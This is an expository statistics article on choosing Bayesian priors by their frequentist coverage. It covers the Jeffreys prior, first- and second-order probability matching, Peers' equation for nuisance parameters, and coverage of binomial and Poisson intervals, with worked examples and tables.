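# Choosing Bayesian priors by frequentist performance: probability-matching and risk-based priors, and the objections to them

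## Priors, credible intervals and repeated-sampling coverage

Bayesian statistics assigns a probability distribution to an unknown quantity, such as the average effect of a drug. An analyst starts with a prior, the distribution chosen before seeing the data, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it to a posterior, which takes the data into account. Philosophers and many statisticians interpret the prior as a record of someone's beliefs. Other statisticians choose a prior whose answers would perform well if the same kind of data were collected many times. This standard comes from frequentist statistics, which assigns probabilities to data and methods but never to a fixed unknown. Both Bayesians and frequentists have objected to using it in a Bayesian calculation.

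A statistical model is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each value of a parameter θ. Write f(x | θ) for the probability, or probability density, of data x when the parameter is θ. With x held at its observed value and θ free to vary, the same expression is the likelihood, which ranks parameter values by how well they predicted the data. If the prior density is π(θ), Bayes' theorem gives the posterior density

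π(θ | x) = f(x | θ) π(θ) / ∫ f(x | t) π(t) dt.

The denominator only makes the total posterior probability equal 1. A 95% credible interval is any interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability, and the usual choice leaves 2.5% on each side.

Most real models have several parameters, of which the investigator cares about one. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) consider particle physicists who count events in a detector. The count follows a Poisson distribution with mean sε + b, where s is the rate of the process, ε combines the detector's efficiency and running time, and b is the background. The physicists want to estimate s, the parameter of interest, but the data also depend on the nuisance parameters ε and b. A Bayesian gives all three a prior and integrates the posterior over ε and b.

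### Where a prior comes from

Subjective Bayesians treat a prior as a description of one person's beliefs. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined someone's probability for an event as a betting rate, the number p at which she would swap a prize S, payable if the event happens, for a certain payment of pS. Her rates are coherent if no set of bets, each acceptable to her at those rates, would together lose her money for certain. Rates that break the rules of probability fail this test. Leonard Savage started in 1954 from preferences instead. He showed that when a person's choices among gambles satisfy his consistency axioms, a unique probability function, paired with a scale of utilities, represents them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, orthodox Bayesians in de Finetti's style add only the requirement that people update by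 conditioning on what they learn. On this view, a prior centred on zero with standard deviation 1 is right for exactly those people who would bet that way, regardless of how often the resulting intervals contain the true value.

In an older practice, which involved no bettor, Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace used a constant prior for an unknown parameter. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, notes that this "inverse probability" was central to statistics for most of the nineteenth century. The subjective school developed only in the second half of the twentieth. Berger advocates the older approach, but these dates are not disputed. A constant prior has the defect of depending on the scale chosen for the parameter. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, gives the example of a standard deviation σ: a prior that is uniform for σ is not uniform for σ², and there is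 no reason in the problem to prefer one scale. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys removed this defect with a rule that gives the same answer on every scale.

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) = E[(d log f(x | θ)/dθ)²] is the Fisher information and the expectation is over data from the model at θ. The information is large where a small change in θ greatly changes the distribution of the data. With several parameters, the prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. If φ is a smooth one-to-one function of θ, the information about φ is I(θ)(dθ/dφ)². Its square root includes the factor |dθ/dφ| by which any density changes under a change of parameter, so applying the rule to θ or to φ gives the same posterior. For the success probability of a yes-or-no trial, the prior is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1−θ)^(−1/2), which rises as θ approaches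 0 or 1. For the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, I(θ) is constant, so the prior is flat over the whole real line.

A flat density over the whole line has infinite total mass, so it is not a probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Bayes' theorem often turns an improper prior into a proper posterior, but not always. When Heinrich and colleagues considered the prior 1/s for their event rate s with a positive background, the posterior put all its mass at s = 0 whatever the count, so every upper limit was zero.

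### Coverage, and its average over the prior

Frequentists judge an interval by how the procedure behind it performs over repeated data sets. If data sets x are drawn from f(x | θ) with θ fixed, and an interval A(x) is computed from each, the coverage C(θ) is the probability that A(x) contains θ. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose coverage is at least 95% at every value of θ. Coverage is thus defined with the data random and the parameter fixed, whereas a credible interval is based on a probability distribution for the parameter given the observed data. For point estimates, the corresponding measure is risk, which is the expected loss, such as squared error, over repeated data sets at a fixed θ.

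The two kinds of interval have a connection that holds for every proper prior, meaning one whose total mass is 1. Average the coverage of a 95% credible interval over the prior, and the result is exactly 95%:

∫ C(θ) π(θ) dθ = 0.95.

The identity holds because both sides equal the probability that A(x) contains θ when θ is drawn from the prior and x is then drawn from the model at that θ. Averaging over x with θ held fixed gives C(θ), and averaging C(θ) over the prior gives the left-hand side. Alternatively, for any given x, the distribution of θ is the posterior, and A(x) holds 95% of it by construction, so averaging over x gives 0.95. Harris and Breheny prove the identity in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025), and Heinrich and colleagues extend it to nuisance parameters, where the average has to run over those as well.

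The proof assumes that the model is correct and that coverage is averaged over the same prior used in the analysis. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) illustrates this with many laboratories, each studying a different parameter drawn from some common distribution. If the investigators use that distribution as their prior, 95% of their intervals will contain the true parameter values in the long run, but this is not guaranteed if they use a different prior.

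Credible intervals have the right coverage on average over their own prior. The dispute is about the coverage C(θ) at each fixed θ. Someone who distrusts every available prior has good reason to care about coverage at each θ, because a procedure that covers 95% of the time at every θ will do so across any sequence of problems, whatever their parameter values. Berger (2023) derives this from the law of large numbers in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, and the problems need not be of the same type. In *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, Bayarri and Berger (2004) add that Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals, had this use on different real problems in mind. Textbooks instead describe imaginary repetitions of a single problem.

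### A normal mean worked through

Suppose x is a single observation from N(θ, 1), the normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is N(0, 1). The prior and the data carry equal weight, so the posterior mean is halfway between 0 and x. The posterior is N(x/2, 1/2), which has standard deviation 0.707 and gives a 95% credible interval of x/2 ± 1.386.

Now fix θ and write x = θ + z, where z is standard normal noise. The interval contains θ when |x/2 − θ| ≤ 1.386, which is the same as |z − θ| ≤ 2.772. Hence

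C(θ) = Φ(θ + 2.772) − Φ(θ − 2.772),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The estimate x/2 has variance 1/4 and bias −θ/2, so its risk under squared error is (1 + θ²)/4.

With a flat prior, the posterior is N(x, 1) and the interval is x ± 1.96. The interval contains θ exactly when |z| ≤ 1.96, a condition that does not depend on θ. The coverage is therefore 95% for every θ, and the risk of the estimate x is 1 for every θ.

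| True θ | Coverage, N(0, 1) prior | Coverage, flat prior | Risk of x/2 | Risk of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 95% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 78.0% | 95% | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 41.0% | 95% | 2.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 11.0% | 95% | 4.25 | 1 |

The N(0, 1) prior gives an interval 29% shorter than the flat-prior one, and it still covers more than 95% of the time as long as θ lies within about 1.13 of zero, a range that holds 74% of the prior probability. Coverage is worse at values the prior makes unlikely, and falls to 11% when θ is 4 from zero. A subjectivist who truly holds this prior may not mind, because they give a probability of only about 1 in 16,000 to θ being further out than that. But if the prior is too narrow, and the parameters that turn up in practice follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, the average coverage of the nominal 95% interval is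 62%. This worry is realistic, as Berger's 2023 paper describes overconcentrated priors as a well-known fault of eliciting beliefs from people.

A flat prior can lose its good coverage when the parameter is bounded. If θ cannot be negative, as with a mass or a concentration, an analyst may truncate the prior at zero. *Classical and Bayesian statistical methods for low-level metrology* (2024) attributes inconsistent coverage in measurement problems to this truncation. In the extreme case, θ = 0, an interval that leaves 2.5% of the posterior on each side has zero coverage because it always starts above zero.

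Constant coverage depends on the fit between the prior and the model, and a non-uniform prior can achieve it. For the mean lifetime θ in an exponential model, the prior 1/θ gives 95% credible intervals exactly 95% coverage at every θ. This prior is flat in log θ, and taking logarithms turns the problem into one about location, like the normal mean. Harris and Breheny, who plot the same normal model with 80% intervals, write that no non-uniform prior can give constant coverage, which is too strong.

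The averaging identity is also much less useful with an improper prior. Such a prior has infinite mass, so there is no ordinary average over it, and one has to take a uniform prior on a bounded range and let the bound grow. Heinrich and colleagues do this for the simplest version of their counting problem, with no background and a known ε. The flat-prior 90% upper limits cover 100% of the time when s is small and never less than 90%, yet the limiting average is exactly 90% because very large values of s dominate it. They call the result "of academic rather than practical interest", which seems fair.

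### When the data swamp the prior

In large samples much of this trouble goes away. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem concerns n independent observations from a regular model: one with a fixed, finite number of parameters, whose distributions change smoothly with θ, whose Fisher information is positive, and in which enough data can tell different parameter values apart. Let θ₀ be the true value, and let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate, the value at which the likelihood peaks. If the prior density is continuous and positive at θ₀, then as n grows the posterior approaches the normal distribution

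N(θ̂, 1/(n I(θ₀))),

and the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set shrinks to zero. The prior appears nowhere in the limit. Roughly speaking, the likelihood narrows to a peak of width 1/√n, and across so narrow a range any continuous prior is nearly constant and cancels out of Bayes' theorem. Over repeated samples θ̂ varies around θ₀ with the same variance, 1/(n I(θ₀)), and so the coverage of a 95% credible interval tends to 95%.

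John Hartigan showed in 1966 that, for a single parameter, the coverage of the equal-tailed credible interval misses its target by at most a constant divided by n, the number of observations. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites the result as a reason to use credible intervals even without the subjective interpretation. Berger finds it astonishing because it holds for essentially any prior that rules out no parameter value. In the normal example with the N(0, 1) prior and the unfavourable value θ = 4, coverage rises from 11% with one observation to 78.5% with ten, 93.3% with a hundred and 94.8% with a thousand. The shortfall from 95% drops from 1.7 percentage points with a hundred observations to 0.17 with a thousand, which is consistent with Hartigan's bound.

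However, the total error is split unevenly between the two tails. With a hundred observations, the true value lies above the interval in 5.8% of data sets and below it in 0.9%, when both figures should be 2.5%. Errors in the coverage of a single tail generally shrink only like 1/√n, but a prior that solves a matching equation can make them shrink faster.

The theorem also holds θ₀ fixed while n grows, whereas a confidence interval must have its stated coverage at every θ for the n in hand. With a hundred observations and the same prior, coverage at θ = 40 is about 2%. A subjectivist will correctly reply that nobody who expected θ = 40 would have used that prior, but that is a point about beliefs and doesn't change the coverage.

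Choosing a prior by its performance therefore matters most where the theorem is of little help, as in small samples. Ghosh remarks that even the choice among default priors affects the conclusions in small or moderate samples, though probably not in very large ones. In models with many parameters, even a large data set may hold little information about each parameter. For example, a thousand observations, one on each of a thousand separate normal means, provide no more information about each mean than there was about the single θ in the table. In irregular models, such as one where θ marks the end of the range in which data can fall, the posterior need not become normal even in large samples.

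## Matching coverage with one unknown parameter

Clarke and Ghosal (2008) point out in *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* that smooth priors all lead to the same posterior in the limit, so matching coverage there cannot single one out. Matching coverage at the next level of accuracy can single out a prior if we use one-sided bounds.

Write θ_γ(x) for the posterior γ-quantile, the value with posterior probability γ below it. With γ = 0.95 it is an upper credible bound. A prior is quantile matching if, with θ fixed and the data X random,

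P(θ ≤ θ_γ(X) | θ) = γ + a small error

for every θ and every γ between 0 and 1. Matching is first-order when the error is of order 1/n and second-order when it is of order n^(−3/2). Kuffner, in *Objective Bayes and Conditional Frequentist Inference*, calls the same two conditions second-order and third-order.

One-sided bounds are the test because two-sided intervals benefit from a cancellation. For a smooth prior the error in the coverage of a bound starts with the term

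φ(z_γ) B(θ) / √n,

where z_γ is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, φ is its density, and B(θ) depends on the prior and the model but not on γ. The coverage of a 95% equal-tailed interval is the coverage of its upper limit, θ_0.975, minus that of its lower limit, θ_0.025. The corresponding normal quantiles are 1.96 and −1.96, where φ has the same height, so the leading errors subtract to zero under any smooth prior. This explains Hartigan's 1/n bound, and how the N(0, 1) prior could keep nearly 95% coverage while missing far more often on one side than on the other. An engineer who wants to know whether a failure rate is safely below some limit cares about only one of those sides.

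### When a fiducial distribution is a posterior

The first results were about exact matching. In 1930 Ronald Fisher proposed a way to get a distribution for a parameter without a prior. Suppose a single continuous observation x has distribution function F(x | θ), which falls as θ rises. Fisher held x at its observed value and treated 1 − F(x | θ), which rises from 0 to 1 as θ increases, as a distribution function for θ. He called this the fiducial distribution. Its γ-quantile is an exact confidence bound, because over repeated samples F(X | θ) is uniform between 0 and 1 at every θ. Statisticians argued for decades about whether they could also treat the fiducial distribution as an ordinary probability distribution.

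Dennis Lindley asked in 1958 when a fiducial distribution is the posterior from some prior. The fiducial density is −∂F/∂θ. The posterior density is π(θ) ∂F/∂x divided by a normalising factor m(x). If they are equal, then

(−∂F/∂θ) / (∂F/∂x) = π(θ) / m(x),

so the ratio on the left has to split into a function of θ and a function of x. Let τ(θ) and u(x) be functions whose derivatives are π(θ) and m(x). The equation then holds exactly when F depends on x and θ only through the difference u(x) − τ(θ). In other words, on the new scales u is τ plus noise whose distribution does not involve τ, as with a normal mean. Since dτ/dθ = π(θ), the prior is flat in τ. *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (2020) states the theorem in this if-and-only-if form, for smooth models with one parameter and one-dimensional data.

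Lindley's condition is restrictive, but some standard models satisfy it, including the exponential after taking logarithms. Welch and Peers (1963), in *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, extended the positive half of the result to samples in which no single summary carries all the information about the location, as with the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. They held fixed the differences between the observations, because the distribution of these differences does not depend on θ. Among samples with the same differences, a flat prior gives bounds with exactly the stated coverage, so coverage is also exact over all samples.

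### Two derivations of the Jeffreys prior

For models that are not location problems in disguise, Welch and Peers looked for a prior whose bounds are nearly exact, and they arrived at the Jeffreys prior. Ghosh gives a short argument for why. In a large sample the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is approximately normal with mean θ and variance 1/(nI(θ)). The trouble, compared with a normal mean, is that this variance changes with θ. So change the scale. Let ψ = g(θ), where g′(θ) = √I(θ). To a first approximation a smooth function multiplies a small error by its slope, so the variance of g(θ̂) is

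g′(θ)² / (nI(θ)) = 1/n,

which is the same everywhere. On the ψ scale the problem is approximately that of a normal mean with known variance, where a flat prior matches exactly. A flat prior on ψ is the density dψ/dθ = √I(θ) on θ. For a binomial proportion p the new scale is 2 arcsin √p, and for a Poisson mean μ it is 2√μ.

This makes the answer plausible but does not establish its accuracy. The normal approximation to θ̂ has an error of order 1/√n, mostly from skewness. The prior's effect is of the same order, so a proof has to account for both.

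Welch and Peers did this by brute expansion. A later method, the shrinkage argument, needs less algebra. Ghosh credits the idea to Philip Dawid and much of its development to J. K. Ghosh (a different statistician), and Kuffner finds its first use in a 1990 paper by Bickel and J. K. Ghosh. It begins with a refinement of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Let Î be the information in the observed sample, per observation, and let a₃ be the third derivative of the log-likelihood at θ̂, divided by n. The posterior density of T = (θ − θ̂)√(nÎ) is

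φ(t) [1 + n^(−1/2) {a₃t³/(6Î^(3/2)) + t π′(θ̂)/(π(θ̂)Î^(1/2))}] + O(1/n).

The term in a₃ comes from the skewness of the likelihood, and the other correction from the slope of the prior at θ̂.

Now bring in a second, auxiliary prior π̄. It is positive only on a short interval and falls smoothly to zero at both ends. Take the bound θ_γ(x) computed from π, and ask what posterior probability π̄ gives to θ lying below it. The two posteriors share the skewness term, which therefore drops out, leaving

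γ + n^(−1/2) φ(z_γ) Î^(−1/2) [π′(θ̂)/π(θ̂) − π̄′(θ̂)/π̄(θ̂)] + O(1/n).

Next, average this over data sets drawn at a fixed θ. To the accuracy required, that only replaces θ̂ by θ and Î by I(θ). Then average over θ with weight π̄(θ). By the same double averaging that fixed the mean coverage of a credible interval in the first place, the result must equal the coverage of the bound averaged over π̄. One part of it is the integral of I(θ)^(−1/2) π̄′(θ), and because π̄ is zero at the ends of its interval, integration by parts moves the derivative from π̄ to I(θ)^(−1/2). The average coverage is then

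γ + n^(−1/2) φ(z_γ) ∫ B(θ) π̄(θ) dθ + O(1/n), with B(θ) = (1/π(θ)) d/dθ [π(θ) I(θ)^(−1/2)].

The last step is to shrink the interval supporting π̄ to a single value of θ. The average coverage over the interval then becomes the coverage of the bound at θ, which is γ + n^(−1/2) φ(z_γ) B(θ) + O(1/n). This result does not depend on the choice of the auxiliary prior π̄.

First-order matching requires the leading error to vanish at every θ, which means

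d/dθ [π(θ) I(θ)^(−1/2)] = 0.

So π(θ)I(θ)^(−1/2) is constant, and π is the Jeffreys prior up to a constant factor, which cancels in Bayes' theorem. This is the only solution, but the corresponding equation usually has many when the model contains nuisance parameters. Risk-based arguments also lead to the Jeffreys prior, as the least favourable prior in large samples.

On the ψ scale, where the information is constant, B(θ) is the slope of the log prior density. A prior that rises with ψ shifts the posterior bounds upwards, so an upper bound covers too often and a lower bound too rarely. Only a prior that is flat in ψ shifts them in neither direction.

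### Five waiting times

Suppose an engineer records five independent waiting times from an exponential distribution with unknown rate λ. The likelihood is proportional to λ^5 e^(−λS), where S is the sum of the five times. Whatever the true rate, λS has a gamma distribution with shape 5. With a flat prior on λ, the posterior distribution of λS is gamma with shape 6. The true rate therefore lies below the posterior 95% quantile whenever λS falls below the 95% quantile of the shape 6 distribution, which happens 97.9% of the time.

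The information about λ in one waiting time is 1/λ², so the Jeffreys prior is 1/λ. This prior lowers the shape of the posterior to 5, so the two gamma distributions coincide and every bound is exact for any number of observations. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for several cases, including a prior flat in the mean waiting time 1/λ.

| Prior | Observations | True rate below 95% quantile | True rate below 5% quantile | Coverage of 90% interval |
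|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in λ | 5 | 97.9% | 12.4% | 85.5% |
| Flat in λ | 20 | 96.8% | 7.9% | 88.9% |
| Flat in λ | 100 | 95.9% | 6.2% | 89.8% |
| Flat in 1/λ | 5 | 88.5% | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| 1/λ | any | 95% | 5% | 90% |

The two flat priors differ only in the scale chosen for the parameter, but they err in opposite directions. If the five waits total ten hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1.05 per hour under a flat prior on λ and 0.92 under the matching prior, a difference that could affect a maintenance schedule.

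For the flat prior on λ, B(θ) = 1, so the formula predicts an error of 0.103/√n in each of the two bounds, or about one percentage point with a hundred observations. The actual errors in the table are 0.9 and 1.2 points. They nearly cancel in the 90% interval, whose coverage is off by only 0.2 points.

### Second-order matching

In the exponential example the Jeffreys prior removes the whole error. In general it leaves a term of order 1/n, and a prior that removes this as well has to satisfy a further equation, which Rahul Mukerjee and Dipak Dey published in 1993. With g₃(θ) = −E[d³ log f(X | θ)/dθ³], Ghosh gives it as

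(1/3) d/dθ [π(θ) I(θ)^(−2) g₃(θ)] + d²/dθ² [π(θ) I(θ)^(−1)] = 0.

A second-order prior must also be first-order, so the Jeffreys prior is the only candidate. Substituting π = √I and simplifying shows that it is second-order exactly when the score, d log f(X | θ)/dθ, has the same skewness (third moment divided by I(θ)^(3/2)) at every θ. If the skewness varies, no second-order prior exists.

Welch and Peers had already found this condition in 1963, and their calculation shows why nothing can be done when it fails. They took the posterior probability below the true θ and converted it to a normal score z, which would have exactly a standard normal distribution if matching were exact. The choice of prior can shift the mean of z to zero, and the Jeffreys prior does so. To the next order the variance of z is then

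1 − κ′(θ) / (6n√I(θ)),

where κ(θ) is the skewness of the score. The prior has been used up in fixing the mean, and there is nothing left with which to correct the variance. DiCiccio, Kuffner and Young (2015), in *Objective Bayes, Conditional Inference and the Signed Root Likelihood Ratio Statistic*, find the same division of labour in a different quantity. Their statistic measures how far the log-likelihood drops between its peak and a given parameter value, with a sign for the direction. First-order matching makes its posterior mean agree with its mean over repeated samples, and second-order matching does the same for the variance.

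Location and scale families meet the condition. So do exponential family models, which have density exp(θx − c(θ) + h(x)), when I(θ) = (a + bθ)^(−2) for constants a and b. Ghosh's text gives I(θ) = exp(cθ) instead. That must be a slip, since it would include the Poisson distribution, which fails the condition because its score becomes less skewed as the mean grows.

The standard example of failure is the correlation ρ of two normal variables with known means and variances. The information in one pair of observations is (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²)², and the third moment of the score is −2ρ(3 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²)³. The skewness is −2ρ(3 + ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)^(3/2), which is zero when ρ = 0 and close to −2.8 when ρ is near 1, so no prior gives second-order matching for this model. The practical loss seems slight, however. At ρ = 0 with 20 pairs of observations, the coverage of a nominal 95% upper bound is about 94.6%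 by the variance formula.

Welch and Peers removed the 1/n error in such models by letting the weight on θ depend on the level γ of the bound, multiplying √I(θ) by exp(−z_γκ(θ)/(12√n)). The 95% bound and the 90% bound then come from different priors, so no single posterior distribution gives both. Welch and Peers warned that the 90% bound might not even fall below the 95% bound, as it should. This did not trouble them much, because they wanted confidence bounds and never meant the weights as probabilities. They described their solutions as Bayesian in form "mathematically, although not logically". The problem is more serious for a Bayesian, because seeking more accurate coverage than the Jeffreys prior provides can mean giving up Bayesian inference.

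### Counts, where no prior matches

The derivations also assume continuous data. With counts, they fail at the first order, and no choice of prior can fix this.

Let X be the number of successes in n trials with success probability p. X can take only n + 1 values, so any rule that turns data into intervals produces at most n + 1 intervals. As p moves past the end of one of them, the coverage jumps by the probability of the corresponding count. This jump is of order 1/√n when p is well away from 0 and 1, which is as large as the error that a matching prior is supposed to remove. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, conclude that noticeable oscillation is unavoidable unless the procedure adds a random element, such as a coin toss.

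Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior for p is a beta distribution with parameters X + 1/2 and n − X + 1/2. The limits that Brown and colleagues tabulate for n = 30 show why coverage jumps. With no successes the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.080, with one success from 0.004 to 0.145, and with five from 0.067 to 0.327. With six successes it starts at 0.088. A value of p just below 0.080 is therefore inside the interval whenever X is between 0 and 5, so its coverage is 97.1%. Just above 0.080, the interval for X = 0 no longer contains p, and coverage drops to 88.9%.

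The usual textbook interval, the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, is a good deal worse. Brown and colleagues calculate that with p = 0.5 its coverage is 95.1% for 17 trials and 91.9% for 40. With p = 0.005, coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Jeffreys interval or one that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927.

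They are also impressed that the coverage of the Jeffreys interval, averaged over all values of p, is very near 95% even in small samples. This is weaker evidence for the prior than it looks, because their average gives equal weight to every p. By the averaging identity, intervals from a uniform prior would average exactly 95%, whatever their coverage at particular values. The average absolute error in coverage is more informative, because overcoverage at one p cannot make up for undercoverage at another. On that measure the Jeffreys interval is comparable to Wilson's and much better than the textbook interval.

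Moreover, the interval that Brown and colleagues recommend differs slightly from the one the prior gives. When X = 0, an equal-tailed interval would start above zero, so they set the lower limit to zero, and they likewise set the upper limit to one when X = n. Coverage still dips sharply when p is near 0 or 1, and they remove these dips by further adjusting the limits for the most extreme counts. Without those further adjustments, a Poisson approximation puts the dips near 0 at about p = 0.11/n and p = 2.5/n, where coverage is about 90% however large n becomes. A statistician who studies rare defects may well be working in that range.

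The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, has at least 95% coverage at every p. Its lower limit is a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters X and n − X + 1, and its upper limit is a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters X + 1 and n − X. These distributions are the posteriors from two different priors, proportional to 1/p and 1/(1 − p). The first prior lowers the lower limit and the second raises the upper limit, so the interval is wider than the one from the Jeffreys prior, which is their geometric mean. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", which is a fair complaint if the goal is coverage near 95%, but not if coverage must never fall below 95%.

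Event counts in physics raise the same difficulty, and the parameter may also have a boundary. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, considers a count with mean θ + b, where b is a known background and the signal θ cannot be negative. With b = 5, he computes 68% intervals from a flat prior on θ and from the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√(θ + b). With either prior, the intervals cover too often at some values of θ and too seldom at others. Compared with a standard frequentist interval, the flat-prior interval has much higher coverage for weak signals and lower coverage for moderate ones. Porter's intervals contain the values with the highest posterior density and do not leave equal tails, so they do not test quantile matching cleanly, but a physicist might report such an interval. Porter recommends the Poisson counterpart of the Clopper–Pearson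 interval.

He also finds it odd that the Jeffreys prior in this problem depends on the background. This suggests to him that the prior does not really capture a degree of belief about the signal. With b = 5, the prior density at θ = 0 is 2.2 times the density at θ = 20. If better shielding cuts the background to 0.2, the ratio becomes 10, although the shielding has no bearing on how strong the source is likely to be. The dependence arises because the Fisher information averages over all the data the experiment could have produced, so the prior changes with the experiment's design, including its stopping rule.

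## Matching coverage with several unknown parameters

With one unknown parameter, only the Jeffreys prior is first-order matching. When a model also has nuisance parameters, many priors can be first-order matching, and the Jeffreys prior may not be one of them. Suppose a laboratory takes five measurements from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are both unknown. The information matrix is diagonal, with entries 1/σ² for μ and 2/σ² for σ, so the square root of its determinant gives a Jeffreys prior proportional to 1/σ². Under this prior, the 95% upper bound for σ exceeds the true value in only 88.7% of samples, while a prior proportional to 1/σ gives exactly 95%.

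### The equation of Peers

H. W. Peers worked out in 1965 which priors are first-order matching when there are nuisance parameters. Let θ₁ be the parameter of interest and θ₂, …, θ_p the nuisance parameters. Write I^(jk) for the entry in row j and column k of the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The prior π(θ) is first-order matching for θ₁ when

Σ_j ∂/∂θ_j [π(θ) I^(j1) / √I^(11)] = 0,

where j runs from 1 to p.

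In a large sample, the inverse matrix gives the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate of θ₁, I^(11)/n, and its covariance with the estimate of θ_j, I^(j1)/n. Dividing the ratio I^(j1)/√I^(11) by √n therefore gives the amount by which the estimate of θ_j tends to be off when the estimate of θ₁ is one standard error too high. For j = 1, this amount is the standard error itself.

These p numbers form a vector at each point of the parameter space. The equation multiplies each vector by the prior density and requires that the resulting flow have no net outflow anywhere, like the flow of an incompressible fluid. Where there is a net outflow, the posterior bounds for θ₁ are too high. To leading order, the coverage of an upper bound is off by the left-hand side of the equation times φ(z_γ)/(π(θ)√n). With a single parameter, I^(11) is 1/I(θ), and the equation becomes the one that the Jeffreys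 prior solves.

With several parameters, the equation usually has many solutions, because it restricts how the prior changes along the arrows but not across them. One can choose any positive values for π on a surface that the arrows cross, and the equation then determines π along each line of flow. However, Staicu and Reid (2008), in *On probability matching priors*, describe the equation as hard to solve in general, and some statisticians solve it numerically.

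### Orthogonal parameters

In 1989 Robert Tibshirani found a large class of cases in which the solution is immediate. Two parameters are orthogonal if their joint entry in the information matrix is zero, which makes the errors of their estimates uncorrelated in large samples. If θ₁ is orthogonal to every nuisance parameter, then I^(j1) = 0 for every j except 1, and I^(11) = 1/I₁₁. Only one term of the sum remains:

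∂/∂θ₁ [π(θ) / √I₁₁(θ)] = 0.

The solutions are

π(θ) = √I₁₁(θ) · h(θ₂, …, θ_p),

where h is any positive function of the nuisance parameters. The factor √I₁₁ is the Jeffreys prior for θ₁ when the nuisance parameters are held fixed. The function h remains arbitrary because the equation has no derivatives with respect to the nuisance parameters.

Orthogonality is less restrictive than it sounds, because with a single parameter of interest one can always redefine the nuisance parameters to be orthogonal to it. David Cox and Nancy Reid showed this in 1987, although the redefinition also requires solving a differential equation.

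Staicu and Reid recommend setting h = 1. When the parameters are orthogonal, the best-fitting values of the nuisance parameters hardly change as θ₁ varies over its plausible range. A smooth h is therefore nearly constant across those values, and it changes the posterior probabilities for θ₁ only by an amount of order 1/n. In one example, they use logistic regression on 77 urine samples to estimate how strongly calcium concentration predicts the presence of crystals, with five other explanatory variables in the model. Their matching prior gives a 95% interval of 0.321 to 1.211, compared with 0.322 to 1.208 from an accurate frequentist approximation and 0.317 to 1.250 from the usual normal approximation.

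However, an effect of order 1/n can be large in a small sample. In the normal model, μ and σ are orthogonal. When μ is of interest, √I₁₁ is 1/σ and h can be any function of σ, so every prior that depends on σ alone is first-order matching. When σ is of interest, a first-order matching prior must be 1/σ times a function of μ. The table below gives the exact performance of three priors with five observations.

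| Prior | Coverage of 95% interval for μ | True σ below 95% quantile | True σ below 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 97.9% | 98.6% | 9.9% |
| 1/σ | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 1/σ² (Jeffreys) | 91.7% | 88.7% | 2.6% |

All three priors are first-order matching for μ, yet the coverage of their intervals ranges from 91.7% to 97.9%.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, say that the Jeffreys prior gives the wrong "degrees of freedom" here. Let S be the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean. Over repeated samples, S/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, because estimating the mean uses one up, but under the Jeffreys prior its posterior distribution is chi-squared with n degrees of freedom.

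The error grows with the number of unknown means, because each one adds a factor of 1/σ to the Jeffreys prior. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott studied an extreme case, in which many pairs of observations share one variance but each pair has its own mean. Ghosh shows that under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior for the variance concentrates at half the true value as the number of pairs grows. A prior proportional to 1/σ and flat in all the means gives bounds on the variance with exact coverage for any number of pairs.

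### When second-order matching fixes the prior

Requiring second-order matching often determines h. Suppose θ is the parameter of interest and there is one nuisance parameter λ, orthogonal to θ. The condition that Ghosh gives then reduces to

∂/∂λ [h(λ) c(θ, λ)] + (h(λ)/6) ∂κ(θ, λ)/∂θ = 0,

with c(θ, λ) = E[∂³ log f/∂θ²∂λ] / (I_λλ √I_θθ).

Here κ is the skewness of the score for θ. In some one-parameter models, variation in this skewness ruled out second-order matching. The function c measures how the curvature of the log-likelihood in θ, and so the precision of the estimate, changes with λ. If c is zero everywhere, h drops out of the condition, so every first-order matching prior is also second-order matching if κ does not vary with θ, and none is if it does. If c is not zero, the condition determines h up to a constant factor, provided that the same h solves it at every θ. If no single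 h does, no second-order matching prior exists.

For the normal mean, c = 1 and κ = 0, so h must be constant and the only second-order matching prior is 1/σ. For the standard deviation, c = 0 and κ is constant, so 1/σ times any smooth function of μ is second-order matching. Ghosh's text swaps these two results, and a direct calculation confirms the correction. Under the prior 1/σ², the posterior for μ is a Student t distribution with n degrees of freedom instead of n − 1. Each limit of the 95% interval for μ therefore has a coverage error of about 0.057/n in large samples, and an error of order 1/n is too large for second-order matching.

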